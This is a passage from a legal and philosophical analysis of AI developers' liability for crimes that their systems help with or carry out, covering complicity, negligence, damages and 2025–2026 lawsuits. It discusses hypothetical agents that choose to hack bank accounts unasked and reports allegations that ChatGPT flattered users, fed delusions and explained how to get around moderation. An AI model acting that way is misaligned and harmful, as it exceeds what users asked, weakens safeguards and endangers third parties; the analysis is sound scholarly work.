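The developer's own monitoring could provide that evidence. If an employee reads an alert about the theft and leaves the thief's account open, the developer's position looks much like Backun's. If an automated filter raises an alert that nobody reads, it is unclear whether the developer knows about the theft. Developers therefore have a reason not to check, although deliberately avoiding knowledge risks a finding of wilful blindness. In *Taamneh*, the Court also found no duty to cut off customers who misuse a communication service,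 but it did not have to consider a service that carries out the customer's crime.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

A developer might argue that the thief would otherwise have used a competitor's system. Gardner calls this the "arms dealer" defence. Suppose a dealer sells weapons that a rival would otherwise have sold to the same buyer on the same day. The number of weapons sold stays the same, but Gardner says the dealer must still justify his own sales. He can cite the sales the rival would have made only if he sold in order to prevent them, and a dealer who sold for the money did not.

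Some developers may therefore have a defence. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the forefront. On Gardner's view, that is the right kind of reason, provided it actually guided the decision. The thefts avoided must also have been worse or more numerous than the ones Anthropic's own systems make possible.

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans to eat. In the first raid, each bandit takes one person's bowl. In the next, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. By that reasoning, a developer whose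 system makes each of a million thefts very slightly easier cannot claim that it did no harm.

Glover is less strict when somebody else really would have done exactly the same thing. He thinks we should then look for side effects, such as encouraging other people to join in. For example, a developer's release may push its competitors to release sooner. Without side effects, someone who judges acts only by their consequences has no objection. Gardner would still object, because the developer still made its own contribution.

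For Kaiserman, a contribution is smaller if it is easy to replace. Where guns are everywhere but the victim is hard to find, the person who tracks the victim down contributes more to the murder than the person who supplies the gun. In the earlier example, the release of the system contributed 0.17 to the theft, assuming a 0.1 chance that this man would try to use such a system and a 0.5 chance that one would be on the market. If competitors raise the chance that such a system is on the market to 0.9, the contribution falls to 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.10. If that chance is only 0.1, the contribution rises to 0.50.

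This has the uncomfortable result that each developer becomes less responsible for a theft as more of its competitors release systems that will commit one. If a substitute was certain to be available, the man's request was enough by itself for the theft, and the developer's release contributed nothing to it. Kaiserman could avoid this result by leaving competitors out of the background circumstances, but he would need a reason to do so.

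Courts have been less sympathetic to the defence. In *State v. Tally* (1894), four brothers set out to kill a man, and Tally stopped a telegram that would have warned him. The prosecution could not prove that the warning would have saved him, but the court said it was enough to have deprived the victim "of a single chance of life" (quoted in Kaiserman). An accomplice need not be a but-for cause of the crime, so the existence of other suppliers would not by itself protect a developer that had the required state of mind.

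### When there is no principal

A person can be an accomplice only if someone else, the principal, commits the crime. Kaiserman imagines someone who hands a man a gun, assures him that it holds blanks, and encourages him to fire it at a woman to frighten her. The gun holds live rounds, and she dies. The man did not intend to hurt her, so he did not commit murder, and the person who tricked him cannot be an accomplice to murder. Courts instead treat the man as an innocent agent and the person who tricked him as the killer.

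The same problem arises for Carro and Lagnado's user, who asked only for money and whose system hacked bank accounts to get it. That user committed no theft, and in law the system cannot commit one, so there is no crime for the developer to be an accomplice to, however much its system did. The same is true of the household budget at level 5. Civil law has the same limit. The Supreme Court stressed in *Taamneh* that someone must commit the wrong that the defendant is accused of aiding.

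Innocent agency does not fill this gap, because an ordinary developer does not intend the hacking, whereas the person with the loaded gun knew what would happen. Kaiserman adds that the doctrine cannot apply to nonproxyable crimes, which a person cannot commit through someone else. For example, someone who encourages a man with amnesia to marry, knowing that he has forgotten his wife, does not commit bigamy.

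The law of complicity therefore covers the developer when a thief uses its system, but not when the system does something criminal that nobody asked for. In that case the developer can still be responsible, but only for its own wrongdoing, such as releasing an agent it knew tended to hack or failing to run tests that would have revealed this tendency. Kaiserman's proposed crimes would also cover a culpable developer here, since they do not require a principal.

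A developer can also be directly at fault in other cases. Gardner argues that one person can be both a principal and an accomplice, which he calls "double trouble". A developer that skips its safety tests and then keeps serving a man it knows to be a thief has itself done wrong and may also be complicit in what he does.

### The developers' own rules

Developers have published rules about which harmful requests their systems should refuse. These rules draw many of the same distinctions as the law, though they don't determine legal liability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates harm that comes from harmful instructions from harm that comes from a system's mistakes or from its pursuing the wrong goals. OpenAI regards harmful instructions as especially difficult, because refusing them protects other people but limits the user's freedom. Its systems should generally follow instructions unless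 a specific rule forbids it, such as the rule against helping with illegal activity. But they should never adopt goals beyond what their instructions imply. The *Model Spec* is therefore strictest at level 5, where the developer can't be an accomplice because there is no principal.

Anthropic's constitution treats facilitated harm as less serious than direct harm, but not as harmless. Under the constitution, Claude should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether the request calls for step-by-step instructions or general information, whether Claude would be a distant cause or a direct contributor, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. The last factor gives some weight to the arms dealer's point, but it is only one consideration among several.

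Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine all the people who might send the same message and to choose the best response to the whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others are acceptable to answer even if most senders do. This approach makes an answer to one user more like a product on general sale. It also gives much more weight to the developer's statistical knowledge that some users are thieves than the courts did in *Backun* and *Taamneh*, where they asked what the supplier knew about a particular crime.

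## Does the user's own choice end the developer's liability?

A developer that never wanted the theft is probably not an accomplice to it, but the company can still sue it for negligence. An American court would usually require the company to prove five things:

- the developer owed it a duty of care
- the developer breached that duty by acting carelessly
- the company would not have suffered the loss otherwise
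- the loss is within the scope of the developer's liability
- the loss is a kind of damage that the law compensates

The developer's lawyers will argue that the thief's free choice to steal, rather than anything the developer did, caused the loss. This argument mainly concerns the fourth requirement, but it also affects the first and third.

### Duty and breach

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American negligence law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 7, people ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. People who did not create the risk usually have no duty to protect others from it. The developer will therefore argue that it only failed to stop a thief, and the company will argue that the developer created the risk by releasing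 a system that breaks into networks on request. The company's argument is more convincing at level 3, where the system did the breaking in, than at level 1, where it only explained how thieves work.

Another problem for the company is that it lost only money. American courts generally recognise no duty to avoid carelessly causing purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's person or property. There are exceptions, but many courts would dismiss the claim for this reason alone. Suppose that the break-in also destroyed some of the company's equipment.

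Judge Learned Hand, who decided *Peoni*, proposed a well-known test of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a filter costs $3 million a year and would prevent 20 thefts a year averaging $200,000 each, it saves $4 million, and leaving it out is careless. But if it also blocks honest security testers, at a cost to them of $2 million, leaving it out is reasonable.

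Hand's calculation uses only statistics. Knowing that some customers are thieves does not make a developer their accomplice, but it can make the developer's conduct careless. Under Section 19 of the *Restatement*, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's wrongdoing.

### Would the theft have happened anyway?

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened, and the company has to show that the developer's carelessness was more likely than not to have been one. Replacing skill makes this easier to prove. If p₁ is the chance that a theft succeeds with the AI and p₀ is the chance that it succeeds without it, then the chance that a successful theft depended on the AI is

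(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/U

where U is the uplift ratio p₁/p₀ that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. The formula assumes that the AI never spoils a theft that would otherwise have worked. The result is above one half whenever U is above 2, and some courts have used the same "doubling of the risk" rule in cases about toxic chemicals.

In the earlier example, the novice's chance of success rose from 0.02 to 0.60 and the expert's from 0.55 to 0.60. The chance that the theft depended on the AI is therefore 0.97 for the novice and 0.08 for the expert. A company robbed by an expert would probably lose its case at this point, even if the developer had been just as careless.

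However, these figures compare the theft with what would have happened if the thief had no AI, while the law asks what would have happened if the developer had been careful. If the developer's only fault was to leave out a filter, the company that was robbed must show that the filter would probably have prevented the theft. The novice might have reworded his request until it got through, or tried a competitor's system. The table uses invented figures for such a filter and assumes that a competitor's system would have helped him just as much.

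| Requests the filter stops for good | Refused novices who switch to a competitor | Chance of theft with the filter | Chance that the filter would have prevented this theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The developer wins on this point only in the first row. In the second row, it avoids liability because its competitors were no more careful, and in the third because the filter it should have installed doesn't work very well.

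The arms dealer's excuse, that someone else would have supplied the same help, is therefore more useful in a negligence case than in a complicity case, since an accomplice need not be a but-for cause. When two careless acts were each enough to cause a harm, courts treat both as causes. That rule does not obviously apply here, because the competitor's system played no part in the theft. A judge may still be reluctant to excuse one careless developer on the ground that another would have been careless too.

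### A free choice after the carelessness

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives the classic account of why a later choice can matter. In one of its examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are dying, someone else deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say the second person caused the forest fire and the first did not. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames, the first man would have caused it. Their principle is that a free, deliberate and informed human act, intended to bring about the harm, breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and that harm. Lawyers call such an act an intervening act.

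The thief in the running example meets all three conditions. "Informed" means knowing what one is doing, and he knew he was taking someone else's money, even though he did not know how to break into a network.

Hart and Honoré distinguished causing harm from giving someone else the opportunity to do it, and accepted that the law can hold people liable for either. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for about two hours to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief chose freely, but the decorator still had to pay, because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out.

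The *Restatement* turns this into a general rule. Under section 29, careless people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. In the standard illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. Handing it over was careless because she might have shot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. Section 34 applies the same rule when a force of nature or another person's independent act also contributed to the harm.

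A user's free choice to steal does not end the developer's liability if the risk of theft is what made it careless to release the system without a filter. But if the thief spends the money on a fast car and runs someone over, the developer is not liable for that injury, even though it would not have happened without the system.

The exception is large because it covers every case in which the defendant's carelessness consisted of making a crime easier, and those are the cases in which a criminal's choice is most likely to come between the carelessness and the harm. Without the exception, decorators would have little legal reason to lock doors. But it also means that someone who was careless for two hours may have to pay for a deliberate crime that somebody else committed. How courts divide the damages between the two is a separate question.

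### Enabling torts

The law professor Robert Rabin called these cases "enabling torts" in a 1999 article of that name. In a typical case, the defendant leaves the keys in a car, and a thief takes it and injures someone. Courts have disagreed about whether such defendants are liable. In *Vining v. Avis* (1977), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a claim against a rental company that had left a car at an airport with the key in the ignition, in an area where car theft was common.

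Courts often limit this kind of liability by finding that the defendant owed no duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, people shot with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing and distribution. New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that the manufacturers owed them no duty. The court was concerned about the enormous number of possible claimants and the several sales between each manufacturer and the shooter.

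An AI developer could make the same argument about the number of claimants, since anyone with a bank account is a potential victim of its users. It would have a weaker argument that the wrongdoer was remote because, unless it has let people download the system, it keeps the control over each use that a gun manufacturer loses when it sells a gun.

Rabin's category also includes negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend, even though he chose to shoot her.

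The user in the running example is an odd fit for this doctrine. People who lend cars worry about drivers who lack skill, but this user was harmless until he gained it. His intention makes him dangerous, so the company would have to show that the developer had reason to know of it. It could do so if the man had described his plan and one of the developer's employees had read it. Without evidence like that, the company would do better to argue that the developer was careless towards the public.

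### When the system picks the method

At level 4 the thief asks for the company's money and the system decides to break into the accounts. The developer might argue that the system's decision was an intervening act. But Hart and Honoré's principle applies to free and informed human acts, and there is little reason to think present systems make such choices. They also thought an abnormal coincidence could break the chain, such as a tree that happens to fall on someone a careless driver has just injured. The system's decision is not a coincidence of that kind, because the system was built to find its own way to a goal.

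Even if the system's choice counted as an independent act, section 34 would make the developer liable for it whenever that choice was one of the risks that made the release careless. Courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how a harm came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were foreseeable. A developer that should have expected thefts is likewise liable for a theft carried out in an unusual way.

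The argument is stronger when the user did not ask for anything illegal. Carro and Lagnado's user asked only for money, and the system hacked bank accounts to get it. If the developer's only fault was leaving out a filter for criminal requests, the hacking is outside the scope of liability, like the child's broken toe. Leaving out the filter was careless because some users have criminal aims, and this user had none. The victims would have to find another fault, such as inadequate testing. The same applies at level 5.

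American policy makes this difficulty more important. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts say existing law may not cover agents that go rogue. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflicts over who will pay.

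### Suing over the product

The company could instead claim that the system was a defective product. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable however careful it was. It has a design defect if its design is unreasonably dangerous. It can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings or instructions, but a warning would hardly have helped here, since telling the thief that the system could be used to rob companies would only have encouraged the theft.

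If a system that the developer trained to refuse thefts usually does so but occasionally helps with one, a court would more likely treat the failure as a feature of the design than as a manufacturing defect, because every user gets the same model and no single copy is faulty. A manufacturing defect would suit the company better, because it would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

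Courts use two main tests for design defects. The risk-utility test closely resembles Hand's test for carelessness, and usually requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This second test fits the case awkwardly because the consumer was the thief, and the product did what he expected. Victims who are not customers can sue too, but a court would have to ask what ordinary users expect of an AI system, rather than what the thief wanted from it.

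Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, which can include deliberate wrongdoing by others. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista*, someone pushed an entertainer who was wearing an oversized mask, and the weight of the mask injured his neck as he fell. Nevada's Supreme Court decided in 1995 that a jury could find the push foreseeable, and so could hold the manufacturer liable for leaving out a safety harness. But courts have generally refused to call a gun defective for firing when a criminal pulls the trigger. A developer would compare its system to the gun. The injured party would answer that nobody has built a gun that can distinguish a robbery from target practice, whereas developers already train their systems to refuse some requests.

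Product liability applies only if the system counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people became seriously ill after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held in 1991 that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. An AI that only informs its user resembles the encyclopedia, but product liability should become easier to establish as the system does more of the work itself, such as breaking into a network, because it then resembles a machine.

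A federal court in Florida has treated a chatbot app as a product for some purposes. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead, in an order that Garcia (2025) refers to in her written testimony to the US Senate. The judge accepted that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the app was defective.

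### The Florida State University shooting

Several lawsuits now test these arguments on real crimes. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner. Her *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence, gross negligence, defective and negligent design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment. A survivor sued separately in August, according to Sutton (2026), *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

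Joshi alleges that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, supplied information, some basic skill and encouragement:

- Information: it told Ikner when the student union was busiest, and what usually brings a shooting national news coverage.
- Skill: it identified his stepmother's guns from photographs and explained how to load and operate them.
- Encouragement: it flattered him over several months, inflamed his delusions, and helped convince him that change can require violence.

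On Joshi's account of the day, the skill ChatGPT supplied made little difference. She says that shortly before the attack, Ikner asked ChatGPT how to load and operate a shotgun, but that the shotgun failed to fire. He then fetched a handgun. ChatGPT had earlier told him that this gun had no safety to switch off, but that information replaced little skill.

The information may not have been a but-for cause either. The shooting began just before noon, within the busy period that ChatGPT had described, but a student could easily have known when his own student union fills up for lunch. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri made a similar point to the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public internet sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. He was arguing, in effect, that the uplift U is close to 1.

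Joshi's case therefore depends heavily on encouragement. If Ikner would not have attacked anyone without it, ChatGPT was a but-for cause of the deaths even if the facts were freely available. Encouragement that worsened a delusion would also weaken the claim that he acted freely in Hart and Honoré's sense. But the answers that Joshi quotes at length are factual, about crowds, news coverage and the likely public reaction to a shooting, and none of them urges him to attack. She also says that he planned the shooting to get national attention, which makes it seem less likely that ChatGPT talked him into it.

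She also argues that OpenAI should have noticed. She lists conversations about earlier school shootings, suicide and guns, and says that together they would have alerted any thinking human. She proposes several alternative designs, including software that tries to recognise a user's intentions and sends dangerous conversations to a human reviewer. To satisfy the but-for test, she would have to show that a reviewer would have understood the danger and reached the police in time, even though some of the most alarming exchanges took place on the day of the shooting.

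Joshi argues that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty to protect the public by stating that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". This argument is ambitious, since courts rarely turn a mission statement into a duty to everyone. She also makes the more ordinary argument for a duty, that OpenAI released a product that created a foreseeable risk.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Its lack of knowledge is a good defense against negligent entrustment, which depends on what a supplier had reason to know about a particular person. It is a weaker defense against the design claims, because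 a manufacturer can be liable for a foreseeable type of misuse without knowing who will commit it.

The widow has also had to answer a free speech defense, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. American courts have allowed at least one comparable claim. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the relatives of three murder victims could sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had used. However, the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI is unlikely to concede that. No ruling on OpenAI's motion had been reported by early December 2026.

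### When the developer has already seen the danger

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, come closer to negligent entrustment. The attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in February 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) relays Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. OpenAI's own account of her conversations indicates that she was still using ChatGPT that autumn.

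The claimants in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in California to dismiss the claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

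The comparison with therapists helps OpenAI, because a company that provides a general-purpose chatbot does not treat its users as patients. But it helps only against the claim that OpenAI should have warned someone. People who create a risk have a duty of care even without a special relationship, so *Tarasoff* is irrelevant if ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. If so, ChatGPT supplied skill as well as information.

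OpenAI replies that the claimants quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that the company's software detected something wrong many times. According to IT之家, OpenAI adds that she complained about the newer version of ChatGPT, said she would switch to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90 per cent less. That supports the argument that refusals are less likely to stop a user who is ready to move to a competitor.

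In a North Carolina case, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him. He survived an alleged poisoning in 2025 and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on nine counts in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises the allegation that ChatGPT first fed her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, as Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports. No ruling on these allegations had been reported by early December.

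If the allegations are true, Gates has a better claim than Joshi on two points. First, his wife could not have looked up a plan written for one person's circumstances, so the plan is level 2 help rather than level 1. Second, if ChatGPT produced both the motive and the method, her choice to poison him was partly a result of the product. Hart and Honoré's principle assumes that the later choice is independent of the earlier conduct, so it has less force when that conduct helped cause the choice. She would be no less responsible, as long as she could still respond to reasons.

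In all these cases a person allegedly carried out the violence, so none of them tests whether a developer is liable when the system performs the harmful act itself, as in the theft from the company.

### Proposals to change the rule

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting and said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. In September 2026 he called for legislation to impose criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, as Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. It would apply to companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. According to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), these companies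 could face large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their activity in Florida.

The proposal is aimed at chatbots that aid or abet crimes, a phrase broad enough to include skill, information and encouragement. A test based on control would suit a developer that runs its own system, because control also distinguishes that developer from the gun manufacturers in *Hamilton*. The test would be harder to apply to a developer that lets people download its system and change the safety settings. A law that punished companies for whatever their chatbots did would also raise a question of fault, because it would not require the state of mind that courts require of ordinary accomplices.

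U.S. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft CLAIM Act in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). As Wu describes it, the draft concerns who can sue, not whether the AI supplied skill, information or encouragement. The robbed company is a third party, since it never used the system and has no contract with the developer. The change would matter most for duty, where the gun victims in *Hamilton* failed. It would not by itself solve the but-for problem, because a company robbed by an expert might still be unable to show that the AI made any difference.

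Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a separate bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

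## How do courts and jurors divide blame and damages?

Suppose the company sues both the thief and the developer, and the court finds the developer liable for carelessness. The jury puts the loss at $1 million and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the thief and 30 per cent to the developer. By the time of the verdict, the thief has spent the money and owns nothing. The company could recover from $300,000 to $1 million, depending on how its state divides damages.

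### One verdict under different rules

Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. The developer, at 30% fault, pays $300,000 of the company's $1 million loss, and the company bears the other $700,000 because the thief has no money. Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the whole $1 million from either defendant. The developer may then claim $700,000 back from the thief, but it will recover nothing while he has no money. The choice of rule therefore decides whether the victim or the other wrongdoer bears the risk that one wrongdoer can't pay.

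Some states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such thresholds "liability cliffs". If the threshold is 51 per cent and the damages are $1 million, a developer with 50 per cent of the fault pays $500,000, while one with 51 per cent pays the full amount.

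Other states divide the share of a defendant who can't pay among the remaining parties, who can include the victim, usually in proportion to their fault. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California court approved a judgment that split an insolvent defendant's share two to one between an injured driver who was 20 per cent at fault and another defendant who was 10 per cent at fault.

Most states also deduct the victim's own share of the fault from the damages. Suppose the company had ignored warnings to update its software, and the jury assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the company, 63 per cent to the thief and 27 per cent to the developer. The table shows what the company would recover in such a state if the thief had no money.

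| Rule | Company blameless | Company 10% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $270,000 |
| Joint liability only from 51% fault | $300,000 | $270,000 |
| Reallocation | $1,000,000 | about $730,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

Maryland and a few other states still follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing from a careless defendant. In those states, the company could lose its whole claim against the developer because of the missed update.

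### When one defendant meant to do harm

Jurors who compare a thief with a careless business will probably put most of the fault on the thief. So under several liability, the worse the crime, the less the victim can collect from the business that should have prevented it. If the jury had split the fault 95 to 5, the company would recover only $50,000 of its $1 million in damages from the careless business.

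The *Restatement* has a special rule for this situation in section 14 of its volume on apportionment. A defendant liable for a "failure to protect the other from the specific risk of an intentional tort" (quoted in Indiana Courts, 2013) must pay the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In the running example, the developer would owe $1 million whether the jury gave it 30 per cent of the fault or 5 per cent.

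This is harsh on a developer that was only slightly careless. The justification is that the developer should have guarded against theft, so the fact that someone committed a theft shouldn't reduce what it owes. That reasoning fits a developer that left out a filter for criminal requests, but it fits less well if the developer only skipped some general safety tests, because those tests were not aimed at any specific crime.

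Courts disagree about the rule in section 14. An Indiana appeals court adopted it (Indiana Courts, 2012), but the state's supreme court declined to do so when it heard the same case the following year. Utah's supreme court held in *Graves v. North Eastern Services, Inc* that the fault a jury divides includes intentional wrongs. A business accused of carelessness in hiring and supervising its employees, as the defendant was in that case, can therefore reduce what it owes by pointing to the person who did the harm on purpose.

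If the user asked only for money and the system hacked bank accounts to get it, there is no intentional wrong, so Section 14 doesn't apply. The jury might then find only the developer at fault, who would owe all the damages under any of these rules. The choice of rule matters most when the user is guilty.

### Contribution instead of fault

Kaiserman proposes in *Partial Liability* that wrongdoers should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. This rule resembles several liability, and if the jury's percentages measured contribution, the company would again recover $300,000. But under the *Restatement*, jurors consider both how badly each party behaved and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm, whereas Kaiserman's rule uses only contribution. With the invented probabilities from earlier, releasing the system contributed 0.17 to this man's theft,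 so under Kaiserman's rule a culpable developer would owe $170,000 whether it had been slightly careless or reckless.

If the system was going to rob the company whether or not anyone asked it to, a culpable developer would owe the full $1 million, because releasing the system was enough by itself to cause the theft. Whether the AI has replaced the user's intent therefore matters more under Kaiserman's rule than under several liability.

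### New rules in Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a law in May 2026 that directly addresses fault for AI systems. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault and takes effect on 1 January 2027. But it covers only claims under the state's anti-discrimination law about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. It could apply if a hiring system unlawfully rejected someone, but not if an AI agent robbed a company.

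The European Union has chosen joint and several liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. If two or more businesses in the supply chain are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

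A thief isn't part of the supply chain, but under another article of the directive, someone else's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a user had an AI system attack a hospital's network and a patient was injured as a result, the patient could claim the full loss from the developer, provided the system was defective. The robbed company would have to rely on national law, because the directive compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

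### How people rate blame for a bank hack

None of these rules specifies how jurors should arrive at figures such as 70 and 30, so it matters how ordinary people judge such cases. Carro and Lagnado ran five studies in which British and American participants read about Henry Brown, whose AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame. In the second study, about 55 people read each of three versions of the story, which match levels 3, 4 and 5 of replacement.

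| What the AI did | User: cause | AI: cause | User: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out an order to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Chose hacking as a way to make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the means, and hardly changed when it also chose the end. But the first version describes Brown as a malicious user who orders a crime, while in the second he innocently asks the system to "generate money quickly", so the drop may be due to his innocence rather than to responsibility moving to the AI along with the decisions. A better test would include a thief who lets the system choose the method. If his blame stayed near 87, delegation would not explain the drop.

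In the version in the last row, Brown only told the system about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign. He did nothing wrong, yet participants gave him an average blame rating of 49. Some may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure, or just because the story mentioned him.

The AI supplied all the technical skill in every version, so this comparison can't show whether skill matters. Participants' explanations in the first study suggest that it matters little. About 26 per cent mentioned intention or foresight and 20 per cent autonomy, but only 6 per cent mentioned anyone's capability.

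Carro and Lagnado contrast their results with an experiment by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, in which one human instigated a harm and another carried it out. People in that experiment generally regarded the human who carried out the harm as the actual cause. In Carro and Lagnado's study, an AI carried out the order, and people rated the human who gave it as more of a cause than the AI. If both results hold, a thief who uses an AI instead of hiring a hacker will look more like the cause of the theft, even though his own skill is the same in both cases.

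### Between a person and a tool

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking without help. The table compares the average blame in the swapped and original versions.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hack the bank" | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| "Hack the bank" | AI | Human | 87 | 57 |
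| "Make money" | Human | AI | 50 | 74 |
| "Make money" | AI | Human | 94 | 26 |

A man who ordered a hack he may have been unable to perform received the same blame as one who performed it himself. This is some evidence that most people don't treat a lack of skill as an excuse. But the man who gave the order also thought of the crime, while the other followed a suggestion, and these differences may cancel out. A cleaner experiment would compare an expert and a novice who give an AI the same order.

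People also judged the AI more leniently than a human in the same role. An AI that hacked the bank after a vague instruction received a blame rating of 74, while a human who did so received 94. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see an AI as less free to disobey.

Although people blame an AI less than a person, they seem to hold it more responsible than an ordinary tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated, on a 200-point scale, how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant 47 points higher. When the driver avoided a crash, the active assistant's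 rating rose by 137 points, so it got much more credit than blame.

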